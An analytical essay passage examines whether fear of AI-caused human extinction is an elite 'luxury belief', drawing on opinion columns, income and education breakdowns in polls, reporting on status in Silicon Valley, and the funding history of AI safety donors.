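The most direct class attack was Toby Young's "No sacred cows" column in The Spectator Australia on 23 May 2026, *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*. It discusses *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary that follows Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, as he warns young audiences about superintelligence. Young calls such warnings an "elite boondoggle" that turns nerdy founders, computer scientists and failed politicians into public intellectuals. He says the warnings find a ready audience because the educated elite has "an inexhaustible appetite for secular millenarianism". He adds that "high-status liberals" enjoy the message because its remedy is more committees, institutes and think tanks, which means more jobs for people like them.

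Young thus says who holds the belief and what they get from it, but not that it harms poor people, so he covers about half of Henderson's definition. He says the harm falls on small startups and on civil rights, which he thinks policymakers neglect while they worry about science fiction. He also concedes that coders, lawyers and accountants have good reason to fear AI. Those are the educated professionals he is mocking, so he has given them a motive for alarm unrelated to prestige.

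His evidence is mostly timing. He thinks it is no coincidence that prophets of AI doom appeared just as the market for climate alarm collapsed, and he compares Gawdat's film to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. But Asparouhova dates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on AI risk to 2005, a year before Gore's film. The decline of climate alarm therefore did not cause people to take up the fear of AI, although it may have enlarged their audience.

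Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the related but more careful argument that the demand for technological apocalypses seems to exceed the supply, since nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were all supposed to end civilization. But each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own assessment. The past failures are a fair reason for suspicion, but they are weaker evidence than they look because no historian could ever record a correct prediction of human extinction.

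Asparouhova gives a subtler account of prestige. Before ChatGPT, she writes, wealthy technologists supported AI safety as a financier might support the arts, because it reassured them that their industry had a philosophical side and wasn't only a way to get rich. She suggests that the industry may also want regulation because, subconsciously, it wants to feel important. But she describes these donors as not very engaged with the danger, so her account explains why they funded the research better than it explains why the researchers were afraid.

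Ella Dawson adds the argument that wealthy people would lose less than others by going without AI. The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, published her *Who's Afraid of AI?* in October 2026. She borrows Milton and Rose Friedman's example of modern plumbing, which would have done little for the rich of ancient Greece because they had servants to carry their water. Dawson uses ChatGPT to plan meals and her garden and to help with research, while wealthy people already have chefs, gardeners and researchers.

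Dawson opens with Jacob Coxon's warning that everyone could soon die, but then answers a different complaint, that AI only benefits the rich. Her main evidence is how many people use AI, including the 38% of adults who, by her figures, use chatbots for tasks at work. But people can find today's chatbots useful and still be right to fear much stronger ones. She also doesn't accuse doomers of showing off.

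Few writers, if any, have called fear of extinction from AI a "luxury belief". Young and Dawson don't use the phrase, and neither does Verdon in the notes or the two interviews. Readers usually assemble the accusation themselves, taking the claim about status from a writer like Young and the claim about harm to the poor from one like Dawson.

Critics on the left also call fear of AI doom a preoccupation of the powerful, but for different reasons. They want more control over AI companies, while Young and Dawson want less. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has long made a similar complaint about harms to people with less power.

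### Who would pay for a delay?

Money can't protect anyone from extinction, so the charge has to be about the harm of slowing AI down. It is strongest as a comparison between the people who call for a delay and a family that has no good doctor or tutor. That family waits years longer for a cheap substitute, and if the economy grows more slowly in the meantime, it also loses wages it needs.

Rich people would lose something from a pause too, but they are insulated if their losses change how they live less than poorer people's losses do. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company might lose more than a cleaner earns in a decade and still be insulated in this sense.

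Some invented numbers illustrate the critic's argument. Suppose that a poor household earns $30,000 a year and a rich one $300,000, and that cheap AI medicine and tutoring would be worth $3,000 a year to each. This overstates the benefit to the rich household, which has less use for them. A five-year delay would cost each household $15,000, which is half a year's income for the poor household and a twentieth of a year's income for the rich one. Relative to income, the poor household loses ten times as much.

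Suppose everyone in both households has 40 years left to live, and each household values a year of life at a year of its own income. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it is worth 1% of 40 years' income, or 0.4 of a year's income, to either household. The table shows this benefit minus the cost of the delay for three reductions in the risk.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Poor household, in years of its income | Rich household, in years of its income |
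|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percentage points | loses 0.48 | loses 0.03 |
| 0.5 percentage points | loses 0.30 | gains 0.15 |
| 2 percentage points | gains 0.30 | gains 0.75 |

The poor household breaks even when the delay cuts the risk by 1.25 points, and the rich household at 0.125 points. Between those figures the accusation is fair, because the rich household gains from a policy that makes the poor one worse off. Both households gain above 1.25 points, and both lose below 0.125 points. In that lowest range, a rich household that supports the delay is also making a mistake at its own expense, though it loses less than the poor one.

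Doomers and accelerationists mostly disagree about which row of the table applies. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that five more years of safety research would halve it, expects the risk to fall by 5 percentage points, four times the reduction the poor household needs. Verdon would put the reduction at zero or less, because he expects any authority able to enforce a delay to become a tyranny. A critic has to settle that disagreement before calling the belief a luxury.

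The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If waiting for AI-designed drugs raised the poor household's own risk of death by 2 points, its break-even point would also rise 2 points, to 3.25. Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths is most damaging to the doomers' case in this form. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction lowers the threshold again, possibly by a lot.

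## Is fear of AI catastrophe an elite view, and does it bring status?

If fear of AI doom is a luxury belief in Henderson's sense, it should be more common among people with higher incomes and more education, and people who voice it should gain standing. Surveys can test the first prediction, but few pollsters both ask about extinction and publish the answers by income or education. Many more ask whether AI will do good or harm in general. Those answers are a poor guide to fear of AI doom, because a clerk who expects to lose her job to AI may say it will do harm without having thought about extinction.

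### Do richer people fear extinction more?

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 adult US citizens on 14–16 August 2025. It asked them to choose up to three of eleven dangers as "the most likely to cause human extinction". It found that 15% of people with family incomes under $50,000 chose "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 21% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more.

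The gap is in the direction the claim predicts, but it is weak evidence. The two groups contained 450 and 242 people, and once we allow for YouGov's weighting, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. Richer people were also more likely to choose nuclear war (58% against 48%) and climate change (37% against 29%), while poorer people were more likely to say they didn't know, so richer people may just have been more willing to name dangers. The question also doesn't measure fear very well, since someone can think AI is more likely than an asteroid to cause extinction without expecting either to do so.

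People in the technology industry don't stand out much either. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry. That group includes many people with no connection to an AI lab, so the result doesn't rule out intense worry among a small group around San Francisco.

By autumn 2026 concern had become too common to belong mainly to an elite. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38% of American adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even without a breakdown by income, that total of 73% implies that concern was common outside the richest fifth of the country, because if everyone in that fifth were concerned, about two thirds of everyone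 else would have to be as well. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll that month in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

These polls followed weeks of alarming news, and Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is easy to agree with. Fewer people agreed with a stronger claim in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Roughly a quarter thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. That quarter represents tens of millions of voters, but it is a small enough share that they could be richer than average, and the YouGov survey is too small to show whether they are.

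The clearest recent change in concern about AI ending humanity has been among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This gives some support to Toby Young's view that the message appeals to "high-status liberals", because a belief that spreads on one side of politics may well be spreading partly through social approval. Liberals might also have reacted to the Trump administration's closeness to the AI industry. Either way, most liberals aren't high-status, and 44% of conservatives share the concern.

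### General unease about AI

On the broader question of whether AI is good or bad, the best-known result counts against the claim that worry is an elite view. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,562 adults by telephone on 3–7 April 2025 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Among people in households earning under $50,000, 59% expected more harm, compared with 30% in households earning above $200,000. Among people without a four-year degree, 48% expected more harm, compared with 36% of those with one. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, also found that people with less education were more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

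Other surveys, however, found some negative views of AI more common among richer or more educated people. In the August 2025 YouGov survey, 40% of those with $100,000 or more thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, against 33% of those under $50,000. The richer group was also more likely to think the benefits were greater, because fewer of them had no opinion. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found that graduates were more likely than people with a high-school education or less to expect AI to have bad effects on privacy, elections, inequality and civility by 2040.

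The difference may come from the wording. Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, whereas YouGov and Elon asked mostly about society. A well-paid graduate can reasonably expect AI to make her own work easier and still think it will damage elections. If she then campaigns to slow AI down, she is giving up something she expects to benefit from. That doesn't fit the idea of a luxury belief, though the loss may hurt her less than it would hurt a poorer person.

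Class may do little to raise or lower concern about AI. A regression by the research group Clearer Thinking explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were about AI. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only traits with noticeable predictive power, and their effects were small. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew Research Center, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

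Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults from June and July, which is the right kind of sample. But it breaks down the answers by party, age and AI use rather than by income or education, so it can't settle whether fear of AI catastrophe is an elite view.

### The worried West

Comparisons between countries give the charge more support. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026 (Begeek, *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall. But *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the United States was one of only three countries where negative feelings about AI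 outweighed positive ones, and that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

GZERO Media described much the same pattern in another 2026 poll. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, while Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many respondents feared that AI would take control, which is closer to a fear of AI doom than to a worry about jobs. An accelerationist could argue that people in poor countries want the growth AI might bring, and that only people who already have good hospitals are secure enough to be so anxious about it.

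The argument has some force, but wealth doesn't predict worry very reliably. The other two countries where negative feelings predominated were Egypt and Palestine, and Singapore, which is very rich, was far more optimistic than the United States. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup suggested to Gault that people already under stress may carry it over into their feelings about AI.

Henderson's theory is about classes within a society, so comparing Nigeria with Canada can't confirm it. Assuming that a pattern among groups must also hold among the individuals in them is known as the ecological fallacy. People in rich countries can worry more on average than people in poor ones even if, within every rich country, poorer people worry more than richer people. Quinnipiac's 2025 figures on daily life suggest that something like this happens in America.

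### Does saying it raise your standing?

Voicing fear of AI catastrophe seems to lower a person's standing in much of Silicon Valley. Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer who goes to the AI industry's parties and interviews its researchers off the record, has written that "doomer" is the lowest-status label there. She explained why in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. She said most of the Valley's factions agree that technological progress is good, so a person who wants to slow AI looks like a pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution.

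As Sun's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarises it, admiration goes instead to people who build something disruptive. Sun's examples are the startups Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". She calls this "vice signalling" and worries that it steers impressionable young people away from safety work. If she is right, the fashionable pose in these circles is closer to e/acc than to fear of AI doom.

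Sun limits the claim to venture capital and startups, which make up most of the technology industry. She says it is less true inside the AI labs, where many people hold the view and it is not unusual for a researcher to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%. Colleagues there respect technical safety researchers, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. But Hinton was famous long before he did so, and his standing made the belief more respectable. For Henderson's theory to apply, the belief would have to raise the standing of the person who holds it.

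A remark Sun made to 80,000 Hours is better evidence for the charge. She said that an executive who doesn't much care about safety might pretend to, because the best researchers do care and won't join a company that doesn't. People usually fake an opinion only when they gain something by it. But the gain here is in recruiting, and the audience is a few thousand specialists, so the remark shows that the concern is valued within a profession, not that it marks anyone as upper class.

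The label "doomer" can also have a worse reputation than the belief it describes. Colleagues may admire a researcher who says she works on alignment but laugh at a "doomer" who expects the same thing to happen. Sun says that Andreessen, Sacks and others on the tech right have used the word loosely and tied it to "woke" politics. They therefore helped create some of the stigma, which would make it odd for them to accuse people of holding the view for prestige.

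The evidence outside technology is thinner. Sun says belief in existential risk is "kind of low status in journalism", where colleagues mock those who hold it as dupes of company hype. She also says senior media people have dismissed fellows of Tarbell, a programme that supports reporting on AI, as shills for Anthropic. Policy staff have had similar trouble over links to EA. Her evidence on universities is one friend's account of a Berkeley doctoral programme in which about half the cohort was graduating early to work at AI labs. That suggests the labs have prestige, or at least money, but it does not suggest that fear of AI brings prestige.

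The charge is most likely to be true in EA circles. AI safety groups offer grants, fellowships and jobs, and someone who takes the danger seriously will find it easier to get them and to make friends. Verdon's point about losing your tribe also applies here. But nobody seems to have measured whether people in EA gain rank by expressing more fear, rather than just being accepted for sharing the common view.

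Researchers could test whether fear of AI catastrophe brings status by adapting Samahita's method. They would show participants two profiles, identical except that one mentions a fear of extinction from AI, and ask how much they respect each person. They would need to ask investors, lab researchers and EA members separately, because the gain in status, which her model calls g, is probably positive among EA members and negative among investors. Until someone does this, Sun's reporting is about the best evidence available, and it rests on one well-connected writer's conversations.

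### Who paid for the concern?

It is much easier to support the narrower accusation that a small, wealthy network developed and funded the fear of AI doom before most people had heard of it. The largest donors have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who gave mainly through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety.

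| Donor | Money given | Interest in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | About $336 million for AI safety by 2023 | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $51 million in grants in 2024, by his own account, with a focus on existential risk | Early investor in DeepMind; led Anthropic's first round |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | His FTX Future Fund planned at least $100 million in 2022 for several causes, including AI safety | FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic |
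| Vitalik Buterin | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 | None widely reported; his fortune comes from Ethereum |
| Elon Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 | Co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI |

A few people are both donors who fear AI and investors in it. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the best-known call for a pause in AI development. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI and publicly disclosed that its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026.

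These holdings are a good reason to scrutinize what the donors recommend, just as a16z's investments are a reason to scrutinize its lobbying. Anthropic's shareholders might gain from safety rules that the company can meet more cheaply than its rivals. But they would probably lose from a general halt, and Tallinn signed the March 2023 letter calling for every lab to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Moskovitz has reportedly moved about $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were also funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which doesn't fit a simple profit motive.

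The network was also less uniform than its critics suggest. Peter Thiel, now a prominent figure on the tech right, gave more than $1 million to the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The donors' share of the money may also shrink, or the kind of donor may change. Sun expects billions of dollars to go to AI-related causes over the next few years from the OpenAI Foundation, older foundations, and lab employees who grow rich when their companies go public. If so, some of the people paying for criticism of AI companies will owe their fortunes to those companies, which is a more serious problem for the field's independence than its members' social class.

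### A belief can start with an elite and then spread

The funding history and the polls don't contradict each other, because a belief can start with one group and spread to others. Medical researchers established in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardly anyone could have worked this out alone, and the researchers were an educated elite with grants and careers to think about. Today people of every class believe it. The idea's origin explains how it reached the public, but it doesn't make a bus driver's fear of cancer an elite opinion. The evidence about tobacco would also be the same whoever had funded the research.

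Fear of AI doom spread in a less orderly way. Much of the public heard it from company executives, whose warnings Sun thinks were often meant for investors and recruits and then spread online. Other hostility to AI developed independently. In Washington, Sun met labour advocates, social conservatives and environmentalists who had only recently taken up the subject, and whose main complaint was that a few rich companies were gaining too much power. Few of them needed Moskovitz's funding to form that view. This weakens David Sacks's claim that EA money is behind public distrust of AI, but more so for general unease than for the specific fear of extinction, which owes much more to the EA network.

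If Henderson is right that elites drop a luxury belief once it becomes common, the donors should be losing interest by now. Concern about extinction has become much more common since 2023, but Tallinn's giving rose from about $44 million that year to $51 million in 2024. So far, the people who funded efforts to spread the fear have behaved as if they wanted others to share it, though it is early to judge, and donors are slow to abandon a cause they have built institutions for.

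Critics of the network can still fairly argue that if millions of people took their fear from the same few researchers and executives, their agreement adds very little evidence that the danger is real. Quinnipiac's 73% is strong evidence that fear of AI is not confined to an elite, but hardly any evidence that AI will kill anyone.
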